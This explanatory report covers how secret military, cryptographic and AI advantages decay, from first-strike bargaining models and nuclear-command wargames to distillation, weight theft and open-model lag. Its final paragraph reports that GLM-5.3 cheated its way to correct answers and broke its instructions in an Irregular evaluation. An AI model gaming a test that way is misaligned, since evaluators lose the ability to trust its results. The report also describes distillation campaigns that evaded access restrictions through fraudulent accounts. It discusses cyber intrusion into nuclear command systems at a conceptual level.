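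States also advertise capabilities they do not have. In 1983 and 1984 the Pentagon tested an interceptor meant to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. To deceive the Soviets, it planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close. The first three interceptors missed too widely for the trick to work. For the fourth test the Pentagon left out the explosives but illuminated the target to make it easier for the interceptor to find, and announced a success. It later abandoned the deception, partly because discovery would have damaged the reputation of American technology. Bluffs like this also give rivals a reason to doubt true claims.

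### Revealing in a crisis

Mahnken thinks disclosure works best in peacetime, because in a crisis leaders are under pressure, information is confused, and a new weapon is unlikely to outweigh their political reasons for fighting. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu are more optimistic in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS. They rely partly on a formal model because states hide or exaggerate their power, which biases the historical record.

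They identify three situations in which revealing a secret capability during a crisis may be worthwhile. It can replace direct military action, as when a government, instead of attacking a satellite, shows that it could disable one. It can reduce the risk in brinkmanship, where each side lets the danger grow, hoping the other will back down. It can also compensate for weakness on the battlefield, since a state whose ordinary forces are losing has more to gain from changing its rival's expectations.

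One advantage of revealing a perishable capability during a crisis is that the rival has little time to respond. If a countermeasure takes a year to build, the capability will outlast a month-long crisis. This argument fails for most software exploits, because the rival may be able to disconnect the threatened computers the same day. Revealing the capability also works only if the rival believes the claim, and in a crisis he has good reason to suspect a bluff.

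### Cryptographic commitments

Cryptography offers two ways to make a claim more believable without giving away the secret. The simpler one is a commitment. The owner writes his secret in a file and runs it through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of digits called its fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to make a second file that matches it. The owner publishes the fingerprint now and the file later, and anyone can then check that he had the file when he published the fingerprint.

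Anthropic used this method when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* says more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. The company published commitments to the details it was withholding, and promised to release those details once patches were in place.

If a secret is short or predictable, an outsider can compute the fingerprints of millions of guesses and look for a match. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file. Until the owner releases the file, readers can't tell from the fingerprint whether the flaw is real. Someone could also commit to a hundred guesses and release only the ones that turned out right, so readers need to know how many commitments remain unopened.

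A commitment therefore does little to deter a rival on the day it appears. But an owner who regularly opened old commitments to flaws that could no longer be exploited could build a reputation over several years. Mahnken makes a similar point about weapons. A state known for having hidden capabilities in the past may make its rivals wonder what else it has, and it can build that reputation while giving up little by revealing capabilities that are nearly obsolete.

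### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without showing why. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a simple example. A program takes two private numbers, adds them and publishes the total, 5. The proof convinces anyone that the program ran correctly on two numbers that add up to 5, but does not reveal whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. It works by turning each step of the program into a mathematical relationship that others can check.

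Google used such a proof in March 2026 for a result about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much internet traffic. A large enough quantum computer could break this cryptography. Bloomberg Law's *Google Paper Warns Crypto on Quantum Risk Ahead of 2029 Timeline* (2026) noted that the researchers did not suggest such a machine exists today. But in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that the attack would take minutes and need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The previous estimate was about 20 times as many qubits.

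Babbush and Neven (2026) withheld their circuit, a sequence of quantum operations, so that attackers could not use it. They also worried that an unsupported claim could itself cause a panic about cryptocurrencies. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, they said that Google had consulted the US government, and urged other researchers to publish in the same way.

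Google first committed to the circuit by publishing a fingerprint of it. A checking program with public code then ran the secret circuit on 9,024 inputs, compared the answers with the correct ones, and counted the operations and qubits. The program generated the inputs from the circuit itself, so Google could not simply pick easy ones. Google then published a proof that the program had finished without finding an error. A circuit that failed on one input in a hundred would have had practically no chance of passing. Rarer errors do not matter much, because the attack still works despite them.

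The proof was only as reliable as the checking program. Two weeks later the security firm Trail of Bits exploited mistakes in that program to forge a proof of a circuit that apparently beat Google's on every measure. The forged circuit broke the rules of quantum computing and appeared to use no Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive type of operation, while Google's circuits needed at least 2.1 million. Google corrected the program, and its scientific claim still stood. But anyone who relies on such a proof needs to examine the software behind it as well as the mathematics.

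The secret lasted about two months. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gave full designs that needed about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. By September, in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) had reported circuits below Google's limits for its faster design, but cautioned that differences in counting and testing prevent a strict comparison.

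Gidney, one of the Google researchers, was not surprised. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he explains that his team had described a key multiplication technique in a paper on another algorithm four months before it published the proof. Anyone who read both papers could combine them. Gidney had found the improvement about a year before Schrottenloher's paper appeared. Nobody is known to have matched it in the months when only the technique was public, but Schrottenloher did within two months of the announcement. This is a single case, and he might have succeeded without the announcement, but the timing suggests that it helped.

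### Why a proof is also a warning

Gidney gives three reasons why such proofs endanger the secrets they protect. Refusing to share a solution attracts people to the problem. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, since researchers no longer fear wasting their time. A proof also identifies someone whom an attacker could force to reveal the secret. He concludes, "We should just publish openly."

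These risks mattered less to Google than they would to the owner of a perishable advantage, because Google wanted people to respond by replacing the vulnerable cryptography. If an intelligence agency proved it could break into a particular program, the program's users would learn that it had a flaw, though not where it was. Knowing that a search could succeed, they could set every available analyst and AI model to work on finding it. They might not even need to find it. In 1927, Moscow replaced its ciphers without having to understand how the British had broken them.

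The agency could make its claim vaguer, for example by proving that it knew of a flaw in one of fifty programs. Its rival would then have more programs to search but would know less about what it stood to lose, so the claim would deter it less.

Many military capabilities would be harder to prove than Google's result. The mathematics of elliptic curves is public, so everyone can agree on what a correct answer looks like. A state trying to prove it could disable a rival's missiles would need a test that the rival accepted, probably using an exact copy of the rival's missile software. Showing that it had this copy would also warn the rival of a spy or a leak.

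## Do short-lived advantages push states to strike first?

If a state would lose a secret capability by revealing it to a rival, it can still use that capability to attack. Waiting looks risky if the secret may not last. Political scientists have therefore asked whether such advantages make war more likely in a crisis, especially between nuclear-armed states.

### Crisis stability

A crisis is stable if neither side gains by striking first. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) uses a narrower definition from the nuclear policy scholar James Acton: "the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first". Two hostile states can meet this definition if each could still retaliate after the other's worst possible attack.

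The American economist Thomas Schelling saw that this reasoning could reverse the usual case for disarmament. *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, gives the example of a limit on missiles (Schelling, 1980). Suppose each missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile on the ground. If both sides have 20 missiles and one side fires all of them, about 10 of the other's survive; with 200 each, about 100 survive. The lower limit may leave the victim too few to retaliate with, which makes a surprise attack more tempting.

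Schelling also described how two sides that both want peace could frighten each other into war. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this could happen to rational players, with each one's fear multiplying the other's.

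Some invented figures illustrate how short-lived advantages might push a state to strike first. Suppose a state would lose 50 if it were struck first, 10 if it struck first, and nothing if peace held. A government that wants peace should still strike if it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 20 per cent. At 10 per cent it will hold back, but it may put its forces on alert. The rival may see this and do the same, which could push the first government's estimate above 20 per cent. If its weapons or communications were so exposed that it would lose 200 by being struck first, it should strike at anything above 5 per cent.

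Such an attack is pre-emptive, because the government expects the enemy to attack. A government may also strike because its own advantage is about to disappear, even if it is certain that the rival wants peace. A convincing promise of restraint from the rival might prevent a pre-emptive attack, but it would not stop a government from using an advantage it is about to lose. It might even encourage the government to strike, since an unsuspecting rival is easier to surprise.

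### Why states fight when a bargain would cost less

Both sides lose something in a war, so both would be better off if they could agree on the same outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that most explanations of war overlook this. They need to show why a government could not do better by negotiating, as well as why it expected to gain by fighting or that no world authority could stop it.

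Fearon found two explanations convincing. The first is that governments know more than their rivals do about their own strength and resolve, and have reason to misrepresent both to get better terms. The second is that governments may be unable to make binding promises, because nobody can enforce them. He was less persuaded by a third explanation, that some issues cannot be divided, because governments can usually link issues or offer compensation.

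Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, put more weight on states' inability to make binding promises. He argued that private information explains long wars poorly and that indivisible issues are really commitment problems too. If power is about to shift, the rising side would like to promise not to exploit its new position. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides know that this promise will be worthless once the rising side is strong, so the declining side may fight now. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe how Powell extended this reasoning to surprise attack. If a state holds back when striking first would help it, the advantage passes to its opponent, which amounts to a large and sudden shift in power.

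A state with a perishable secret faces both an information problem and a commitment problem. Sharing the secret would improve its bargaining terms, but it cannot do so because its rival cannot credibly promise not to use the information. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) gives the example of Pearl Harbor. Japan could not use its planned attack as a threat in negotiations because the United States could not credibly promise to leave its fleet in place once warned.

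### An example with numbers

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and each side loses 0.05 in the fighting, whoever wins. With an even chance of winning, each can expect 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 from a war. A should therefore accept any settlement that gives it at least 0.45, and B should concede anything up to 0.55. The range of settlements that both prefer to war is 0.1 wide, which is the sum of their losses from fighting.

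Now suppose A finds a secret way to disable B's radar, which raises A's chance of winning to 0.7. War is now worth 0.65 to A. B does not know this and will still concede no more than 0.55, so A attacks.

A settlement that gave A 0.7 would still leave both states better off than war. If B knew the true odds, it would expect only 0.25 from a war and would concede up to 0.75. But once A explains why it deserves so much, B repairs its radar, A's chance of winning returns to 0.5, and B has no reason to concede more than 0.55. A could reveal the secret safely only if B made a binding commitment not to repair the radar.

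More generally, if p is A's normal chance of winning, g is the increase from the secret, and the two sides' costs are c_A and c_B, A does better by attacking than by taking the most B would concede when:

p + g − c_A > p + c_B, or g > c_A + c_B

The secret rules out a settlement only if it raises A's chance of winning by more than both sides' combined costs. Here the gain is 0.2 and the combined costs are 0.1. If the gain were only 0.08, war would be worth 0.53 to A, and a settlement between 0.53 and 0.55 would still suit both sides. That range is much narrower, however, and they might fail to agree for other reasons. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* makes the same point about first-strike advantages in general, and says that they rarely outweigh the costs of war.

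The same condition applies when there is no secret. Suppose both sides know that whoever strikes first will win 60 per cent of the time. Each can expect 0.55 from striking first, and they cannot divide a territory worth 1 so that each gets 0.55. This is the situation Schelling feared, and better information would not help.

In the secret case, B might suspect something and offer 0.65 to be safe. Powell calls this a trade-off between risk and return, because a larger offer makes war less likely but gives away more than necessary if the rival would have settled for less. With these figures, B should offer 0.45 and risk a war unless it thinks A is at least two-thirds likely to have a secret advantage. A cannot convince B by claiming to have one, since it would say the same if it had none.

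So far, none of this depends on how long the secret would last. Suppose that A can put off its decision for a year, and that the delay does no harm unless the secret stops working in that time. A then attacks if the secret still works and otherwise settles for 0.55. Waiting is worth 0.55 + 0.1P, where P is the chance that the secret survives the year, so A loses 0.1 × (1 − P) by not attacking now. With P at 0.94, the figure derived earlier from RAND's rate of rediscovery, the loss is only 0.006. With P at 0.28, the figure for a rate of 10 per cent a month, it is 0.072, most of what A stood to gain by attacking. A therefore loses more by waiting for a mediator, a new government or second thoughts when the secret is short-lived, although the attack itself is no more profitable. If the secret is likely to last, A can also settle this dispute and save the advantage for a bigger one, as in Axelrod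 and Iliev's model.

A could also settle peacefully if revealing the secret did not completely destroy the advantage. If B could not finish its repairs during the crisis and A's chance of winning fell only to 0.6, B would concede up to 0.65, which is as much as A could expect from war.

### How nuclear retaliation changes the result

With nuclear weapons, a war can destroy far more than the thing in dispute is worth. A's chance of winning can rise by at most 1, so once the two sides' expected losses add up to more than 1 (the full value of the thing in dispute), no such rise can make an attack worthwhile.

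Even a small risk of retaliation is enough to deter A. Suppose a retaliatory nuclear strike would do A ten times as much harm as the territory is worth. The attack is then worth 0.65 minus ten times the chance of retaliation. Since A might get 0.55 by settling, it should attack only if that chance is below 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, attacking is worth 0.15, far less than even a poor settlement. If B also fears A's nuclear weapons, it will concede more, so A should need even better odds before attacking.

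A secret that only helps A win battles therefore does little harm to nuclear deterrence. The exception is a secret that seems to prevent B from retaliating at all.

### Access to nuclear command systems

Gartzke and Lindsay consider a state that has secretly broken into its rival's nuclear command system. An intruder might blind the sensors that warn of an attack, block or forge the orders sent from command centres to the forces, or interfere with the missiles. Accidents suggest that this is technically possible. NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, has received false warnings because of faulty computer parts and, once, because somebody loaded a training tape for nuclear war into a live system. But NORAD caught these mistakes, and an intruder would have to get past the same checks.

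Nuclear weapons keep their value when a rival knows about them, so both superpowers could display theirs and form a similar picture of what a war would do. If one side secretly gains access to the other's command system, they no longer share that picture, because only the side with access knows that the other's weapons may not work.

In a nuclear crisis, each side tends to raise the danger in the hope that the other will back down. The intruder believes it doesn't need to back down. Its rival also stands firm, taking risks it would never take if it knew that its weapons might not work. The rival's allies may do the same, because they trust it to protect them.

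Most earlier writers worried that a victim would discover the intrusion and fire its weapons before losing them. Gartzke and Lindsay accept this danger but think an undetected intrusion is worse, because a victim that learns of its weakness may decide to compromise. The table shows the outcomes they expect in a crisis. The left-hand column includes false alarms, in which the target wrongly believes an intrusion has happened.

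| | No intrusion | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Target detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War |
| Target detects an intrusion but cannot repair the damage | Rival can bluff, or target fires first | Intruder can extract concessions, or target fires first |
| Target detects an intrusion and repairs the damage | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

Concessions that an intruder extracts are unlikely to last, because the victim can go back on them after making repairs. The intruder therefore has reason to add other threats, such as moving troops, before the victim finishes those repairs.

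Gartzke and Lindsay also explain why a state that disabled an enemy's command system would be unlikely to stop there. The victim would restore its communications, learn how the intruder had got in, and expect a full attack. The intruder would have only one opportunity, so it would have to destroy the victim's weapons while they were out of action. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that the alleged American programme CANOPY WING was meant to prepare for an attack on Soviet forces rather than to replace one.

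Gartzke and Lindsay consider a crisis most dangerous when one side is much stronger, as between the United States and North Korea. The stronger side is more likely to break in undetected, and a small arsenal is easier to destroy. The United States and Russia are less likely to succeed against each other. In all these cases, they think intrusions slightly increase an already tiny risk of nuclear war, and that the possible harm is large enough to make this matter.

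### What players did in the wargames

Nobody has data on real nuclear crises of this kind, so Schneider and colleagues ran a wargame over two years with 580 players in 115 teams. They held it online and at universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only about one in six was an expert on nuclear weapons.

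Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a country in dispute with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the region. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons. Teams chose from sixteen actions and wrote a plan, but did not play against each other.

The researchers randomly gave each team one of four starting positions. Some teams had a secret exploit that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. A third group had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and the control group had neither. The briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly the same words. In both cases, the exploit had a high probability of success, but nobody knew how long its effect would last.

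| Team's position | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | about half as often | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | – | 0 |
| Neither | 28% | – | – | 0 |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert, and the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

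These results are the opposite of what reciprocal fear would predict. Teams that knew their weapons might fail did not rush to fire them first. Among players with only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. Some explained that they doubted their weapons would work.

The teams with an exploit took more risks. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on its command system, often alongside air strikes or other attacks. Just over 30 per cent of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because players trusted the exploit and played down the vulnerability, even though the briefings gave the same warnings about both.

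Several vulnerable teams created a different danger by planning to let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch decision, so that an intruder could not prevent retaliation. One team told its commanders to respond with nuclear weapons even to a successful attack on the command system, so a rival that used its exploit to prevent a nuclear launch would have caused one.

Only about nine teams used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21 and 11 per cent depends on roughly three teams. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is harder to dismiss. If half of the teams had an exploit and it made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from that half is about 1 in 500.

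It is less clear how far the result applies to real governments. The researchers deliberately described an exploit more effective than any state is likely to have, and the players risked nothing by using it. The game also cannot show whether a short-lived exploit is more dangerous than a lasting one, because the researchers told every team with an exploit that its access might disappear. Testing that would require telling half of these teams that their access was secure for years.

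### How rare are such attacks?

History gives some reason to doubt that fear of being struck first often causes war. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found only three that were pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Governments can also have political reasons not to strike first. In October 1973 Israel learned that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but it held back because it did not want to lose American support by starting the war.

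Reiter counted wars that began because a government expected an imminent attack, so his result is weaker evidence about governments that exploit a closing window. When Japan struck Pearl Harbor, it depended on surprise and believed its position was getting worse, but it was not trying to forestall an imminent American attack. Wars of this broader sort seem more common. In a count of 79 major wars since Napoleon's time, between 19 and 33 per cent were preventive or pre-emptive. Few of those wars began because of a secret capability, since most preventive wars concern slower changes in power that both sides can see.

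States have also shown restraint in cyber conflict. Schneider and colleagues cite case studies, experiments and earlier wargames that found little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. Joshua Rovner and Tyler Moore found that states had used cyber capabilities with little blowback. In *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, Buchanan (2017) rejected the version of the argument that Rovner had presented to a general audience.

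This record is reassuring about the kinds of operation tried so far, but nobody is known to have disabled a nuclear command system during a crisis. Attackers may also choose victims for whom hitting back would be too dangerous. Good Authority, a political science website, reports Gartzke's argument that the United States and Israel could attack Iran with Stuxnet partly because their conventional forces made retaliation unattractive for Iran. If so, victims in such cases hold back because they are weaker, and a state as strong as its attacker might respond differently.

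The best reason to expect restraint is that a secret exploit may fail. An attacker cannot rehearse it on the real system without risking discovery, and the target may change its software at any time. Lindsay (2019) wrote that the operational difficulties of gaining covert control over nuclear command systems "cannot be overstated".

In the earlier example, the attacker needed the chance of a launch order getting through to be below 1 per cent. Suppose the target can send the order by any of five independent routes, and the exploit has a 95 per cent chance of blocking each one. The chance that it blocks all five is only 77 per cent, so the order has a 23 per cent chance of getting through. Reducing that to below 1 per cent would require a success rate of about 99.8 per cent on every route. A government that did this calculation honestly would not attack, but many of the wargame teams trusted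 an exploit that came with explicit warnings.

The target's choices also affect the attacker's odds. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command networks are efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled networks make accidental use more likely. In the example, a target that sent every order by a single route would cut the chance of an order getting through from 23 to 5 per cent. A 5 per cent chance is still too high for a rational attacker with these stakes, but an overconfident one could more easily persuade itself that the risk was negligible.

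## How fast does a lead in AI reach rivals?

A lead in AI ends when rivals have models that can do the same things. The leader's model still works as well as before, unlike an exploit whose target has repaired the flaw. Rivals may learn from a release that a result is possible, pick up methods from published papers and departing staff, train their models on the leader's outputs, steal its model, or download an equivalent that someone else has given away. By most estimates in 2026, the best freely available models were four to eight months behind the best American ones.

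### Releases, papers and staff

A developer that releases a model with a new ability shows its rivals that the problem can be solved. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which rivals then put more effort into doing the same. Its example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information was public.

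The speed varies. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, took more than a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first "reasoning" model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4 depended heavily on the scale of its training, while o1 depended on a technique that others could work out.

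Published papers and staff who change employers can save a rival some of this work. Epoch AI doubts that they save enough to make up for having far less computing power. Even a rival that understood a new method at once might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader continued to advance. The leading laboratories also read smaller laboratories' papers and hire their researchers. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could simply copy the leaders' methods.

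Nobody seems to have measured how quickly departing staff carry know-how to a rival. Measuring it would be hard because outsiders can rarely tell whether a laboratory got an idea from someone it hired or developed it independently.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer first collects questions of the kind it wants the student to handle. It sends them to the teacher, often through the same paid service that ordinary customers use, and saves the answers. It then discards bad answers, such as code that does not run.

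The student trains on the questions and answers that remain. It works through each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, estimating how likely each possible next token is. Training adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it give a higher probability to the token the teacher chose. After enough examples, the student can also answer similar questions that the teacher never saw.

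A model may not need many examples to learn a narrow skill. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a 2024 project by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

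DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, so we can compare them with R1 itself. Epoch AI gives these scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
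| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of the teacher's ability, but the smallest scored little better on GPQA than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Students may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates, without much confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so distillation would narrow that gap but not close it.

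Some skills may be hard to acquire from answers alone, because a model has to practise them by trial and error. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test AI models, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 made partial progress on 41 known browser flaws but never built an exploit that could run an attacker's code. The best models built such exploits for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

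The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness, but outsiders do not know how Moonshot trained the model. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, could build such exploits a month later. Its developer, Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China), had trained it by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

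### The accusations of 2026

Laboratories commonly and legitimately use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about customers who distil a competitor's model against its terms of service. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around access restrictions on OpenAI's models and systematically collected their outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

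In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. The White House accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to a commentary published by Federal News Network. In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened to sanction companies whose distillation amounted to theft. On 8 September American agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reported.

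On 30 September, OpenAI also said it had disrupted a campaign by more than 15,000 users to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and attributed the core of the campaign to people linked to Moonshot. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* described a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, to train their own.

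Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. In July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, the former dean of a research institute belonging to the AI company SenseTime, calling the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" from a competitor. Anthropic has a commercial motive for making the accusations, but that has no bearing on whether the fraudulent accounts existed.

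The best independent evidence comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate filings and government documents. In them, Chinese researchers and companies openly described training their models on the outputs of American ones. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers wrote that they had used two OpenAI models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. The documents confirm that the practice is widespread, but no independent party has published account records or server logs that would confirm the covert campaigns.

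It is also unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese developers have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side has published a measurement of distillation's effect.

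The American companies have also made distillation harder. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. That may not be enough to prevent distillation. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that 4 billion are enough to distil R1. A 90 per cent cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, more than enough to distil R1, while a 99 per cent cut would have left it with only 1 billion.

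### Stolen weights and open weights

Someone who stole a model's weights would have the whole model at once, without training anything. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At two bytes each, they would take up 640 gigabytes, about 2,000 times as much as the collection in which the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could still copy them in under an hour and a half. A laboratory can make theft harder by limiting how much data leaves its computers.

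There is apparently no public case of anyone stealing the weights of a leading closed model, so nobody can say how fast this route works in practice. A careful thief would also keep quiet, as Buckeye did about the NSA tool it had acquired. The nearest well-known case is Meta's first LLaMA model, whose weights appeared online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

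An open-weight release makes theft unnecessary, because anyone can download the model. It also lets users run the model privately, adapt it, and rely on it not to change, and lets researchers study it in ways a closed model does not allow. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer can never withdraw the model, monitor how people use it, or stop them from removing its safeguards. A single developer that catches up and publishes its weights can therefore end the leaders' exclusive hold on a capability.

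### How far behind are open models?

Researchers estimate the lag by testing an open model, finding the first closed model with a similar score, and counting the months between the two releases. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open models had been four months behind since January, on an index that combines many tests. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on how researchers convert scores into time.

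CAISI used different tests and found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Its next evaluation of an open model, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), implies a shorter lag of six months, because it compared that model, released in June, with one from the previous December. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

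For cyber tasks, AISI reported in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from 70 tasks that each test a specific skill, and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole computer networks. AISI had fewer of those simulations and treats them as weaker evidence.

In September, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier on cyber tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the same model six to seven months behind. The two competent evaluators differed by two or three months, which is as much as the whole decline in the gap that AISI has measured since 2025. The gap on cyber tasks has probably narrowed, but no one can say precisely by how much.

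*How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, perhaps because developers prepare their models for tests they can see. Private tests can also mislead, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may not run them well.

Comparing release dates also understates the American lead. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. An American laboratory may therefore have an ability months before releasing it. This matters much more to a government that wants to know what its rival could already be using in private than to a customer choosing between products.

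Being a few months behind may also matter less than it used to. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, despite the excitement over its release, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth. A model that is behind the best can still be good enough for many purposes, including attacks on poorly defended computers.

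### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

The clearest case of a rival catching up with a withheld model began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks while security partners tested it. Anyone could then download the model, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

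Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. One of their tests, ExploitBench, asks a model to turn known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working exploits. Mythos Preview built a complete exploit in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50. If the attempts were independent, two equally capable models would differ by at least this much about half the time, so Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 were effectively equal on this test.

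Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for tighter controls on models like GLM-5.3, so it had an interest in making the model look dangerous. But it gained nothing commercially by rating a free competitor as highly as a model it had thought too powerful to release. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's findings broadly matched CAISI's.

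Outside tests also give some reason for caution about GLM-5.3's scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an evaluation by the security company Irregular. The model succeeded at multi-stage attacks, but it broke its instructions in separate tests.

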